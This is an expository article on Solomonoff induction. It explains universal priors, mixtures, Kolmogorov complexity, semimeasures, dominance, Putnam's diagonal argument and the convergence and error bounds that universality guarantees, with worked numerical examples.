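# Universal priors in Solomonoff induction: what universality guarantees, and how one prior can contain another

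## What is a prior over programs?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed in the early 1960s. It treats every prediction problem as the continuation of a sequence of symbols. To predict the next symbol, it uses all the computer programs that could have produced the sequence so far, giving more weight to shorter ones. The theory is based on a universal prior, which assigns a probability to every finite sequence. The prior is universal in the sense that any computable prior gives a sequence at most a constant multiple of the probability the universal prior gives it, and the constant is the same for every sequence. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so people use the theory as an ideal for judging practical methods.

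A constant factor may matter a great deal after a hundred observations but hardly matters after a billion, so how much does universality help a predictor with limited data? And what does a universal prior contain, given that some of its programs are learners with priors of their own?

### Predicting a sequence

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) sets up the basic task as predicting a growing string of zeros and ones. At each step, the predictor has the string so far and must give a probability to each of the two possible next bits. This covers many kinds of data, since a weather record or a text is easily translated into bits. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) held that almost all problems of induction take this form. For instance, sorting pictures into cats and dogs becomes sequence prediction if the data alternate between pictures and their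 labels, ending with a picture whose label is missing.

A prior is a function P that gives each finite sequence x the probability that the data will begin with x. It obeys two rules. The empty sequence has probability 1, and the probability of x divides between its two extensions:

P(x0) + P(x1) = P(x)

Prediction follows by conditioning. The probability that the next bit is b, after the sequence x, is

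P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x)

The choice of P matters so much because it determines every prediction after every possible body of data, with no need for a separate learning rule.

The simplest prior treats the data as flips of a fair coin. It gives each sequence of length n a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so the prediction for the next flip stays at one half whatever the earlier flips were. Pierre-Simon Laplace used a prior whose predictions change with the data. It treats the data as flips of a coin whose bias is unknown, with all biases equally likely at the start. After n flips with n₁ ones, the probability that the next flip is a one is (n₁ + 1)/(n + 2). *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) recounts that Laplace took the sun to have risen on 1,826,213 days since creation and used this rule to put the chance that it would fail to rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

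### Mixtures and their weights

Someone who is unsure which prior to use can combine several. Take priors ν₁, ν₂ and so on, give each a positive weight wᵢ, let the weights sum to 1, and define

P(x) = Σ wᵢ · νᵢ(x)

This mixture is itself a prior. (The literature also uses "prior" for the weights wᵢ; it is less confusing to keep the word for P and to call the wᵢ weights.) To see what the mixture predicts, put the definition into the conditioning formula and multiply and divide each term by νᵢ(x):

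P(b | x) = Σ [wᵢ · νᵢ(x) / P(x)] · νᵢ(b | x)

The mixture's prediction is therefore a weighted average of its components' predictions. The weight of component i after the data x is wᵢ·νᵢ(x)/P(x), called its posterior weight. Each new bit multiplies this weight by the probability that the component gave to the bit. Dividing by the probability that the mixture gave to the bit keeps the sum of the weights at 1, so weight shifts toward the components that predicted the bit better.

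Suppose a mixture gives weight ½ each to a fair coin and the rule "always 1", and the first ten bits are all ones. The coin assigns that sequence probability 1/1024 and the rule assigns it probability 1, so the mixture assigns it ½ · 1/1024 + ½ · 1 = 1025/2048. The coin's posterior weight is (1/2048)/(1025/2048) = 1/1025, and the weight of "always 1" is 1024/1025. The probability that the next bit is a one is then 2049/2050. If the next bit is a zero instead, the weight of "always 1" drops to 0 and the coin's weight becomes 1. These weights never change again, because each update multiplies the old weight and any multiple of 0 is 0.

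### Counting loss in bits

The usual score for comparing predictors here is log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that occurred loses −log₂ p bits. The loss is 0 if p = 1, 1 bit if p = 1/2, and infinite if p = 0. The probabilities that P gives to the successive bits of x multiply to P(x), and the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the total loss on x is −log₂ P(x).

| Prior | Probability of ten ones | Loss on ten ones | Probability that the next bit is 1 | Total loss if the next bit is 0 |
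|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/1024 | 10 bits | 1/2 | 11 bits |
| "Always 1" | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | infinite |
| Equal mixture of the two | 1025/2048 | just under 1 bit | 2049/2050 | 12 bits |
| Laplace's prior | 1/11 | 3.46 bits | 11/12 | 7.04 bits |

The mixture stays within 1 bit of whichever component does better, both on the ten ones and after the zero that follows them. That bit is −log₂ ½, because the mixture gave the better component only half the weight. The last two rows also show how much two sensible priors can differ on the same data. After ten ones, Laplace's prior puts the chance that the next symbol is a zero at 1 in 12, and the mixture puts it at 1 in 2050.

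### From programs to probabilities

The mixture above had two components, and somebody had to pick them. Solomonoff's proposal was to let a universal machine supply them all.

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer, described by Alan Turing in 1936. It has an unlimited tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can compute anything that a person could compute by a fixed procedure. A universal Turing machine can read a coded description of any other Turing machine and then behave as that machine would, much as an interpreter reads a program and carries it out.

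For prediction the machine takes a particular form, which Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, describe. It reads bits from an input tape, one at a time and only when it needs them, and now and then it prints an output symbol that it cannot take back. (Specialists call this a monotone machine.) Now fill the input tape with flips of a fair coin. Any particular program of L bits appears at the start of the tape with probability 2⁻ᴸ, since each of the L flips must come out right. That is where the preference for short programs comes from: every extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits divide it by 1024. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x,

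M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where |p| is the length of p in bits, and the sum runs over every input p that makes the machine print x, possibly followed by more, as long as no shorter beginning of p would have been enough. That last condition prevents double counting.

A toy machine with only two programs shows the link to mixtures. If the first input bit is 0, the machine prints ones forever. If the first bit is 1, it copies the rest of its input to the output. Two inputs yield ten ones: the single bit 0, with weight 1/2, and a 1 followed by ten more ones, with weight 2⁻¹¹. The weights add up to 1025/2048, the same probability that the equal mixture of "always 1" and the fair coin gave. The copying program acts as the fair coin because it passes the coin flips that follow it on the tape straight to the output, so a deterministic machine can contain random processes.

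A universal machine does the same for all machines. The first part of its input selects a machine, the length of that part determines the machine's weight, and the remaining flips are that machine's input. M is therefore a mixture with a component for every machine.

### Self-delimiting codes and Kolmogorov complexity

If every string of bits counts as a complete program, weights of 2⁻ᴸ add up to infinity, because there are 2ᴸ strings of length L and so each length contributes a total weight of 1. Solomonoff's first report, in 1960, fixed this with an extra discount for length, which Gács and Vitányi call ad hoc. A cleaner solution is to use a self-delimiting code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a machine reading bit by bit knows where each codeword ends. For example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 1. By Kraft's inequality,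 the weights in any self-delimiting code sum to at most 1, because an endless run of coin flips can begin with at most one of the codewords.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes a chosen universal machine print x and stop. A string of a million ones has a very short program, consisting of a loop and the number 1,000,000. Hutter gives a bound of about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, plus a constant, on the length of a self-delimiting program for a number n. For a million, this is about 29 bits plus the constant. The shortest program for a record of a million coin flips will almost certainly have to contain the whole record, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one in a thousand of the strings of a million bits can have a program more than ten bits shorter than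 the string itself.

The phrase "a million random bits" is short, but it does not describe any particular string, because it fits a vast number of them. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) make this point in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* using thousand-digit numbers. Many different numbers fit the description "a random number of a thousand digits", whereas only one consists of a thousand nines.

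K depends on the universal machine, but switching machines changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for every x. The constant is roughly the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other, and it can be large. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that any string, however irregular, has a complexity of one bit on some universal machine. They set such machines aside as unnatural, but admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural".

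The same measure applies to priors. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for the prior ν, and Hutter weights each prior in his mixture by 2^(−K(ν)). A fair coin has a short program, so it gets a large weight. A coin whose bias is a random decimal of a thousand digits needs a program of about 3,300 bits, because the program must contain the digits.

### What a computer can and cannot find out about M

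A prior P is computable if some program can take any sequence x and any margin of error, print P(x) to within that margin, and stop. Computability matters here because the class of computable priors is broad but still manageable. It includes any model that a scientist could write down as a definite procedure. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, so every prior in the class can have a positive weight while the weights sum to 1.

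No program can list exactly the computable priors. Such a program would have to determine which programs always halt, and Turing proved that no general method can do this (the halting problem). Leonid Levin avoided this problem by enlarging the class slightly to include priors that are only lower semicomputable and whose probabilities may sum to less than one. A program can list every prior in this larger class, and the mixture over them also belongs to the class.

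Lower semicomputable means that a program can approach the value from below, without any computable bound on the remaining error. To approximate M(x), we can run all programs side by side, a few more steps for each in every round, and add a program's weight to a running total when it prints x. The total never falls, and it tends to M(x). But we can't tell how much is missing at any stage, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print x on the next one. The prediction M(xb)/M(x) is even harder to approximate. Its estimate can fall as well as rise as the two totals grow, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approach the ratio steadily from below.

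Probability is lost when programs stop producing output. Suppose the toy machine is changed so that the input 00 prints ones forever, 01 prints a single one and then computes endlessly without printing anything more, and a leading 1 copies as before. The sequence "1" now has probability 3/4, but its extensions "11" and "10" have only 3/8 and 1/8. The program 01 accounts for the missing 1/4. A function of this kind, with P(x0) + P(x1) ≤ P(x) instead of an equality and at most 1 for the empty sequence, is called a semimeasure. The theory needs semimeasures because no method can filter out all the programs that stop printing in advance. Some writers interpret the lost probability as the chance that the data, or the world, will end. Sterkenburg is unpersuaded, because a possible end could be coded into the sequence like any other event. He regards the semimeasure as mainly a formal device for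 getting a class that contains its own universal members.

At the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, Solomonoff raised the problem of continuing a sequence from its first part. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, wondered whether a machine that had printed the first part would supply a reasonable continuation if left running. Gács and Vitányi report that the idea got stuck there. Solomonoff's 1964 paper offered four models of induction, one of them based on the lengths of inputs to a universal machine, but he wrote in its abstract that "Few rigorous results are presented." The notion of complexity he used is named after Andrei Kolmogorov, who reached it independently in 1963–64. Kolmogorov's student Levin supplied the rigorous version around 1970, while working on complexity and randomness rather than prediction. Solomonoff welcomed it, except that he wanted the probabilities to sum to 1, and he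 had a long technical argument with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay in favour of rescaling M so that they would.

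## What makes a prior universal?

Levin's version of the theory rests on a comparison between priors. A prior P dominates a prior Q if there is a constant c above zero such that

P(x) ≥ c · Q(x) for every finite sequence x

The equal mixture of "always 1" and the fair coin dominates both components with c = 1/2, because each has weight 1/2 in the mixture. The fair coin does not dominate "always 1". It assigns probability 2⁻ⁿ to a run of n ones, while "always 1" assigns probability 1, so c would have to be at most 2⁻ⁿ for every n, and no positive c is. Laplace's prior also fails to dominate "always 1", though the ratio of their probabilities falls more slowly, as 1/(n + 1).

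A prior P is universal for a class of priors if it dominates every member. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) defines this to mean that for every Q in the class there is a constant c_Q > 0 such that, for every x, P(x) ≥ c_Q · Q(x). The order of the quantifiers matters because it lets the constant depend on Q but not on x.

Either change to this order would make the definition useless. If the constant could depend on x, any prior that never gives a sequence probability zero would count as universal, including the fair coin, since we could set c to P(x)/Q(x) for each sequence. If a single constant had to work for every Q, no prior could be universal for the computable priors. For each of the 2ⁿ sequences of length n, some computable prior gives that sequence probability 1. P would then have to give each of them at least c, so their total probability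 would be at least c·2ⁿ, which is more than 1 for large enough n.

Dominance means that P's total log loss exceeds Q's by at most −log₂ c_Q bits, however long the data sequence is. The convergence proofs depend on this bound.

### Three constructions

*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) compares three ways to get a prior that is universal for Levin's class, the lower semicomputable semimeasures. Solomonoff's way is to use M, which is defined by feeding coin flips to a universal machine. Levin's is to list all the semimeasures in the class, give each a positive weight, and take the weighted sum. The weights may sum to less than 1, and they must be lower semicomputable so that the mixture is too. The third way is to accept any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others.

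A few lines of algebra confirm that Solomonoff's construction is a mixture. Write I(i) for the self-delimiting codeword that selects the machine Tᵢ, and p for the rest of the input. The weight of the whole input is a product, 2^(−|I(i)|) · 2^(−|p|), so we can group the inputs by machine:

M(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−|I(i)|) · λᵢ(x)

Here λᵢ(x) is the probability that Tᵢ prints a sequence beginning with x when its input is coin flips. By Kraft's inequality, the machines' weights sum to at most 1.

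The algebra gives a universal mixture only if every semimeasure in the class appears among the λᵢ. Levin showed that they all do (apart from a technicality about the empty sequence, to which every machine gives probability 1). If a program produces rising estimates of ν(x) for every x, we can build a machine for ν by assigning input strings to outputs. Whenever the estimate for x rises, the machine assigns unused inputs to x, with about as much total probability as the estimate rose by. It takes them from the inputs already assigned to x without its last symbol. There are always enough, because ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x). In the limit, the inputs assigned to x have a total probability of exactly ν(x).

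Dominance now follows from dropping all but one term of the sum. If ν is the output of the machine Tⱼ, then M(x) ≥ 2^(−|I(j)|) · ν(x) for every x. If the codeword for Tⱼ is 100 bits long, for example, M assigns every sequence at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that ν assigns it.

### Do the constructions give the same priors?

Mathematicians had long known that Solomonoff's priors and the universal mixtures dominate each other. Wood and colleagues proved the stronger result that the two constructions produce exactly the same set of priors. The algebra above is half of the proof. For the other half, they start with a mixture and build a universal machine with the same weights.

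A codeword's weight is always a power of two, while a mixture's weights can be any positive numbers. To match them, we can give a machine several codewords. A weight of 3/4 is 1/2 + 1/4, so it takes one codeword of one bit and another of two bits. If we can only approximate a weight from below, we can add codewords as the estimate rises. The Kraft–Chaitin theorem ensures that suitable codewords never run out as long as the weights sum to at most 1. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) sharpened the result by showing that we can fix any reasonable list of the semimeasures in advance and still obtain every Solomonoff prior by varying the weights, even if we allow only computable weights that sum to exactly 1.

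Dominance alone allows more priors than this. A universal mixture gives positive weight to every semimeasure in the class, and one of them comes from a machine that never prints anything. The mixture's probabilities for "0" and "1" must therefore sum to less than 1. But a prior can dominate the whole class without losing anything at the first step. To construct one, Wood and colleagues take any universally dominant semimeasure δ and change it as follows:

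- The empty sequence gets probability 1, and "0" and "1" get 1/2 each.
- Every longer sequence gets half the probability that δ gave it.

The new semimeasure δ′ is still lower semicomputable and dominates everything that δ dominates, with constants at least half as large. But its first two probabilities sum to 1, so it can't be a universal mixture or a Solomonoff prior.

After any sequence x of length n, the fraction of M(x) that a Solomonoff prior M loses at the next step is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)). To prove this, take a short program q that reads a self-delimiting code for n, runs the universal machine on the rest of the input until n symbols have appeared, and then stops. Putting q and the shortest code for n in front of any input that prints x, and possibly more, produces an input that prints only x. This adds |q| + K(n) bits, which gives the bound.

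The counterexample is mild because δ′ and δ make identical predictions from the third symbol on. On sequences of two or more symbols, δ′ is half of δ, and the factor of one half cancels when we condition. Wood and colleagues don't have a full description of the priors that dominate without being mixtures. They also leave open whether the extra properties of Solomonoff's priors help with prediction, since the convergence proofs require only dominance.

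### Does every universal prior come from a random program?

Choosing a universal prior is much like choosing a programming language, although δ′ shows that not every universal prior comes from running a random program on a universal machine. Even a prior made by listing hypotheses and weighting them by hand is a random-program prior, provided the list covers Levin's class and the weights are lower semicomputable. The corresponding universal machine has those weights built into its codewords. Levin's construction also gives a machine that produces δ′ from coin flips, but that machine isn't universal.

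The bits of a "random program" also need not come from a fair coin. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, proved that any computable source of random bits gives the same set of priors, provided that no single infinite sequence has positive probability under that source and that the universal machine is compatible with it. For example, the coin could land heads nine times out of ten. A program's weight would then depend on how many heads it contains as well as on its length, so the link between short programs and high probability would be less direct.

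He also showed that a non-universal machine can produce any semimeasure in the class, including M. The construction replaces a few short inputs with many long ones that have the same total probability, so the output probabilities don't change. For any constant c, some outputs then need inputs more than c bits longer than a universal machine would need, so the machine is not universal.

Universal priors outside Levin's class are a clearer exception. Any machine running on coin flips produces a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so a universal prior that is not lower semicomputable can't come directly from a random program. Solomonoff's rescaled version of M is one such prior.

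### Why no computable prior is universal

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that rules out the obvious candidate for a universal prior, a computable prior that dominates every computable prior. Putnam was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to find formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a prediction.

Let P be any computable prior. If P gives some sequence probability zero, it fails to dominate the fair coin, so suppose that it never does. Now build a sequence z one symbol at a time:

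1. Compute P's probability that the next symbol is a one, to within 0.1.
2. If the estimate is below 1/2, make the next symbol a one. Otherwise make it a zero.
3. Repeat.

P gives each symbol of z a probability of at most 0.6, so it gives the first n symbols at most 0.6ⁿ. The procedure is itself a program that computes z, so the prior Q that gives probability 1 to every beginning of z is computable. P would dominate Q only if some positive constant c were at most 0.6ⁿ for every n, which is impossible because 0.6ⁿ approaches zero. After 100 symbols, P's total log loss is at least 73 bits, compared with zero for Q.

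We can construct a sequence that Laplace's prior predicts badly by always writing the symbol to which it gives the lower probability, or a zero if the two are tied. The first prediction is 1/2, so we write a zero. The prior then gives another zero a probability of 2/3, so we write a one, which brings the prediction back to 1/2. Repeating these steps produces the simple pattern 010101…. Laplace's prior gives the first twenty symbols a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million, and it still gives zero and one equal probability for the next symbol.

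Carnap replied to Putnam that he cared only about laws in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. He said no physicist would take seriously Putnam's example, a pattern that holds at the prime-numbered positions. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish such a pattern, so any adequate reconstruction of those methods should be able to as well. Carnap's reply would not save Laplace's prior, which fails on alternation, where each symbol depends only on the one before it. The reply has more force for sophisticated priors, because the program for z has to contain a program for P, so the pattern that the construction produces may be about as complicated as the prior it defeats.

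A mixture of all the computable priors with positive weights dominates every one of them, so by the same argument it can't be computable.

### Levin's larger class

Levin's solution resembles a standard technique in the theory of computation. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that return a number for every number, as f₁, f₂ and so on. Define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. This function is also computable and returns a number for every number, but it differs from every function on the list, so no program can produce such a list. A program can, however, produce a list that also includes functions whose programs run forever on some inputs, because then every program counts. The function g is now on the list at some position k, and the equation g(k) = g(k) + 1 only means that its program never halts on the input k.

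Levin's semimeasures do the same for priors, since listing them only takes a list of all the machines, including those that stop printing. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) notes that for most classes, a mixture of the members falls outside the class. In his thesis, Sterkenburg takes the existence of universal members to be the main reason for introducing the larger class.

Putnam's construction does not yield a computable sequence that M fails to predict. It requires finding a symbol to which M gives low probability. That takes an upper bound on the probability, and running more programs gives only lower bounds, so a symbol whose estimated probability is tiny at first may turn out to be the likely one. There is still a sequence z in which M gives each next symbol probability at most 1/2, but no program can compute z. Leike and Hutter (2015) use this in *On the Computability of Solomonoff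 Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* to prove that M is not computable. If M were computable, z would be too, and M would have to give every beginning of z at least some fixed positive probability. But by construction, M gives the first n symbols of z probability at most 2⁻ⁿ.

Levin needed both changes because approximation from below does not avoid Putnam's argument unless some probability can also go missing. Suppose that the probabilities of all sequences of length n sum to exactly 1. Lower bounds on the probabilities of every sequence except x then give an upper bound on P(x), which is 1 minus their sum. As the estimates improve, the upper and lower bounds converge to P(x), so we can compute it to any desired accuracy. A lower semicomputable prior that loses no probability is therefore computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

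### The predictions are still out of reach

Membership in the class depends on M(x), the probability of a whole sequence. A predictor needs the ratio M(xb)/M(x), the probability that b follows x, and no program can approach this ratio from below. Leike and Hutter first proved this. Sterkenburg gave a shorter proof under the assumption that M eventually learns every computable sequence.

Suppose a program could give ever better lower bounds on M's predictions. We could use it to examine longer and longer runs of ones until it found a run after which M gives another one a probability above 1/2. Such a run must exist, because M learns the sequence of all ones. We write down that run and a zero, then search in the same way for a further run of ones to add before the next zero, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, yet M gives a probability below 1/2 to each of its infinitely many zeros,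 so M doesn't learn it. But M learns every computable sequence, so no such program can exist.

The predictions are computable only in the limit. A program can print estimates that converge to the right value, but we never know how far off the current estimate is, or whether the next one will be better. Leike and Hutter describe this as an anytime algorithm, one we can interrupt at any time and use the preliminary answer.

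Sterkenburg doubts that this makes the ideal achievable. Anyone making a prediction must decide when to stop the program. If a computable rule makes that decision, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule makes it, no one can follow the predictor step by step. This seems right as an objection to calling M a prediction method, but M can still be used as a standard for judging other methods, because dominance holds whether or not anyone can calculate the predictions.

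### Dominating every computable prior

A prior is often called universal if it dominates every computable prior. This short definition is enough for many purposes, but it doesn't make clear that such a prior is never computable, and so lies outside the class it dominates. Two priors can also meet the definition without dominating each other. This can't happen within Levin's class, because each universal member dominates every semimeasure in the class, including the other universal ones.

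For example, take the uncomputable sequence z, for which M never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2. Let P be an equal mixture of M and the rule that the data follow z. P dominates every computable prior because M does. If the data do follow z, P soon gives each next symbol a probability close to 1, while M still gives it at most 1/2, and more data will never bring them together. Long-run agreement is a safe expectation when the data come from a computable source, but dominating every computable prior doesn't guarantee it for all data.

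The short definition also allows priors that lose no probability. Solomonoff's rescaling, the best-known way to get one, divides M(x0) and M(x1) by their sum at each step, so that the two predictions add up to 1. The rescaled prior is never smaller than M, so it dominates everything that M dominates. It is computable in the limit but no longer lower semicomputable. Another approach is to remove from M all the programs that print only finitely many symbols, but Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines the result is not even computable in the limit.

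Sterkenburg asks why we shouldn't simply use a mixture of the computable priors, as Solomonoff had already proposed in 1964. This mixture gives proper probabilities, and it assumes that the data come from a computable source, which is easier to understand than Levin's assumption. If we have already given up on a computable predictor, the case for M over this mixture is mostly technical, since it rests on M belonging to the class of priors it mixes and on our being able to approximate its probabilities from below.

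Hutter compared seven classes of priors and semimeasures, covering stronger and weaker kinds of computability. For all 49 pairings of these classes, he asked whether some member of one class dominates every member of the other.

| Class to dominate | Can a computable semimeasure do it? | Can a lower semicomputable semimeasure do it? | Can a prior that is computable in the limit do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
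| Computable priors | No | Yes, M | Yes, rescaled M |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasures | No | Yes, M | Yes, rescaled M |
| Priors computable in the limit | No | No | No |

If we can number the members of a class, a mixture of them with positive weights dominates the class, but the mixture may not be computable enough to belong to it. Of the seven classes, only the lower semicomputable semimeasures have a universal member. The larger class of everything computable in the limit has none, because Putnam's argument applies there too. A machine that could look up the answers to the halting problem could compute every prior in that class to within any margin, so it could also carry out the construction of z. The resulting sequence would be computable in the limit, and so would the prior that predicts it perfectly.

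A limit-computable semimeasure can dominate classes larger than Levin's, and Hutter points out that no largest such class exists. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who worked on generalisations of Solomonoff's prior, found a natural larger class, the cumulatively enumerable semimeasures, which also contains a universal member.

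## What does universality guarantee?

The guarantees for a universal prior P all start from a bound on its log loss. By dominance, P(x) ≥ c_Q · Q(x), so P's log loss exceeds Q's by at most log₂(1/c_Q) bits on any sequence of any length. If P is a mixture that gives Q a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the excess is at most 1000 bits, or a millionth of a bit per symbol over a billion symbols.

The excess loss is called regret. Sterkenburg uses the regret bound to distinguish two goals for a universal predictor, reliability and optimality. A predictor is reliable if it converges to the true probabilities whichever computable source produces the data, and optimal if it does nearly as well as any computable predictor on any data. The regret bound guarantees optimality without any assumption about where the data come from. Sterkenburg compares this to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach conceded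 that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but tried to show that it succeeds if any method does. Optimality requires the rival predictors to be computable, rather than the source of the data, and this restriction is easier to defend. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, does not face the same computability restrictions as statisticians.

### When the data follow a fixed rule

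Suppose the data follow a computable sequence α, such as the binary digits of π, and let Q be the prior that gives α probability 1. Q's log loss is zero, so P's log loss is at most log₂(1/c_Q) bits over the whole infinite sequence. P's loss grows by at least one bit each time P gives the next symbol of α a probability of 1/2 or less. If Q's weight c_Q is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, this can happen at most 1000 times.

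Hutter states the bound in terms of the probability that P withholds from the correct symbol. Since 1 − p is never greater than −ln p,

Σ [1 − P(αₜ | α₁…αₜ₋₁)] ≤ ln(1/c_Q)

For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the right side is about 693. Because the sum over infinitely many steps is finite, its terms must shrink to zero, so P's probability for the correct next symbol tends to 1.

The same is true of forecasts that reach further ahead. The probability that P assigns to the first n symbols of α falls as n grows but never drops below c_Q, so it converges to a positive limit. The probability of a later stretch, given everything before it, is a ratio of two numbers close to this limit, so it tends to 1 as the stretch starts later, however long the stretch is.

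After n ones, Laplace's prior gives probability (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) to another k ones, and this falls to zero as k grows. So however many black ravens we have seen, the prior gives probability zero to the hypothesis that all the others are black too. An equal mixture of Laplace's prior and the rule "always 1" fixes this problem. After n ones, the mixture gives probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) to ones forever, which is already 11/12 after ten ones. Hutter takes this as a reason to give positive weight to every hypothesis that a program can express.

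### When the source is random

If the source μ is itself random, even a predictor that knows μ keeps losing bits, so we compare P's predictions with μ's probabilities. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After the data x, it is

d = Σ μ(b | x) · ln [μ(b | x) / P(b | x)]

where the sum runs over the possible next symbols b. This is the extra log loss, in natural-logarithm units, that we should expect at the next step from using P instead of μ. Solomonoff published a bound on the total in 1978, and the proof takes three steps.

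1. Add up the divergences over the first n steps and take the average over the data that μ produces. The logarithms of the predictions add up to the logarithm of their product, which is the probability of the whole sequence. The expected total is therefore the expected value of ln [μ(x) / P(x)], where x is now the whole sequence of n symbols.
2. By dominance, μ(x)/P(x) is at most 1/c_μ for every x, so the expected total is at most ln(1/c_μ). If P gives μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), this equals K(μ) · ln 2.
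3. For binary data, write p for μ's probability that the next bit is a one and q for P's. The divergence is always at least 2(p − q)².

Putting these together gives

Σ E[(pₜ − qₜ)²] ≤ ½ · K(μ) · ln 2

where E stands for the average over the data that μ produces. The length of the data does not appear on the right, so the bound also covers an infinite sequence. A sum of squares with a finite average is finite with μ-probability 1, which forces the error pₜ − qₜ towards zero. "With μ-probability 1" means that the sequences on which this fails have a total probability of zero under μ.

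When P is M, the probabilities of the two symbols sum to less than 1. The inequality in the third step still holds, because lowering P's probability for either symbol cannot reduce the divergence. M's constant for μ may also differ from 2^(−K(μ)) by a factor that depends on the universal machine, so *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) adds an unspecified constant to the bound on the total divergence.

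If a source has K(μ) = 1000 bits and we ignore that constant, the expected total squared error is at most ½ · 1000 · 0.693, or about 347. Each step with an error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 34,700. For errors above 0.01, the limit is about 3.47 million steps. These limits apply whichever components of the mixture cause the errors, but they do not specify when the errors occur.

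An average can be low even when there is a small chance of a much worse result. The average alone implies only that the chance of more than 3.47 million steps with an error above 0.1 is at most 1%. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) found a far stronger limit in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*. They measured the gap at each step by the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The chance that these gaps add up to at least ln(1/c_μ) + s is at most e^(−s/2). For a prior that loses no probability, the chance of more than about 71,300 steps with an error above 0.1 is therefore at most about 1 in 22,000.

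P can misjudge the probability of a rare event by a large factor even though the difference p − q converges to zero. Peter Gács proved that the ratio of P's probability to μ's tends to 1 for the symbols that actually occur, but Hutter and Muchnik give an example in which it does not for the others. In their example, the source produces a one at step n with probability 1/(2n³), so with probability about 0.45 it never produces any. Along the resulting run of zeros, M's probability for a one is at least a constant times 1/n². Both probabilities shrink to zero, and so does their difference, but M overestimates the chance of a one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n. That factor might change a decision if a one would be a catastrophe.

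### Guesses and bets

A person who has to act on predictions may care more about wrong guesses than about squared errors. Suppose that one guesser knows μ and always picks the likelier bit, while another does the same with a universal prior. Write E for the number of wrong guesses that the first should expect over some period, and H for K(μ) · ln 2. Hutter proved that the second guesser should expect at most

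H + √(4EH + H²)

more wrong guesses than the first. The excess grows only with the square root of E, so the two error rates converge.

A dice game in Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows how long this can take. One die has two black and four white faces, and the other has four black and two white. The dealer chooses between them by a fixed rule that the player doesn't know. Each round costs $3, and correctly guessing the color returns $5. A player who knew the rule would guess wrong a third of the time and make 33 cents a round on average.

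If K(μ) is 1000 bits, Hutter's bound guarantees that a player using the universal prior is ahead on average after about 229,000 rounds. After a million rounds, that player should expect at most about 31,100 wrong guesses on top of the unavoidable 333,333. Hutter attributes the long wait to noise, since the average profit is small compared with the swing between winning and losing a round. The bound is an upper limit, so the player may get ahead much sooner.

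### Why no predictor can do much better

No method of prediction could avoid errors on this scale for most sources. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sources that each print a different string of 1000 bits followed by zeros forever. Given any fixed rule for guessing the next bit, we can reconstruct the string from the pattern of right and wrong guesses on those 1000 bits, so different strings produce different patterns. There are as many possible patterns as strings, so each pattern occurs exactly once. The average number of wrong guesses is therefore 500, more than 99.9% of the strings lead to at least 450, and one string makes all 1000 guesses wrong.

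Apart from the machine's constant, nearly all of these sources have a complexity close to or slightly above 1000 bits. The universal prior's limit on wrong guesses is about the same number, so for most of the sources it is little more than twice the minimum for any rule. For log loss, the universal prior's limit is even closer to the minimum. No prior can average less than 1000 bits, because the probabilities it gives to the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings sum to at most 1, and the average loss is lowest when they are all equal.

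Hutter's error bound may be slightly looser for random sources. He replaced the fixed strings with strings of biased coin flips, in which the direction of the bias at each step is unknown, and found that the bound is within a factor of two of the best possible. He did not know whether the gap could be closed.

It might still be possible to choose better weights than 2^(−K(μ)). Suppose that someone has another set of weights, w′, that a program can approximate from below. From these weights we can construct a self-delimiting code in which the codeword for μ has about log₂(1/w′_μ) bits. A program for the weights followed by this codeword is then a description of μ, so

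K(μ) ≤ log₂(1/w′_μ) + K(w′) + a constant

If the program for the new weights is 200 bits long, those weights can improve the bound for any source by at most 200 bits plus a constant. Bigger improvements require a longer program, which must in effect contain information about which sources to expect.

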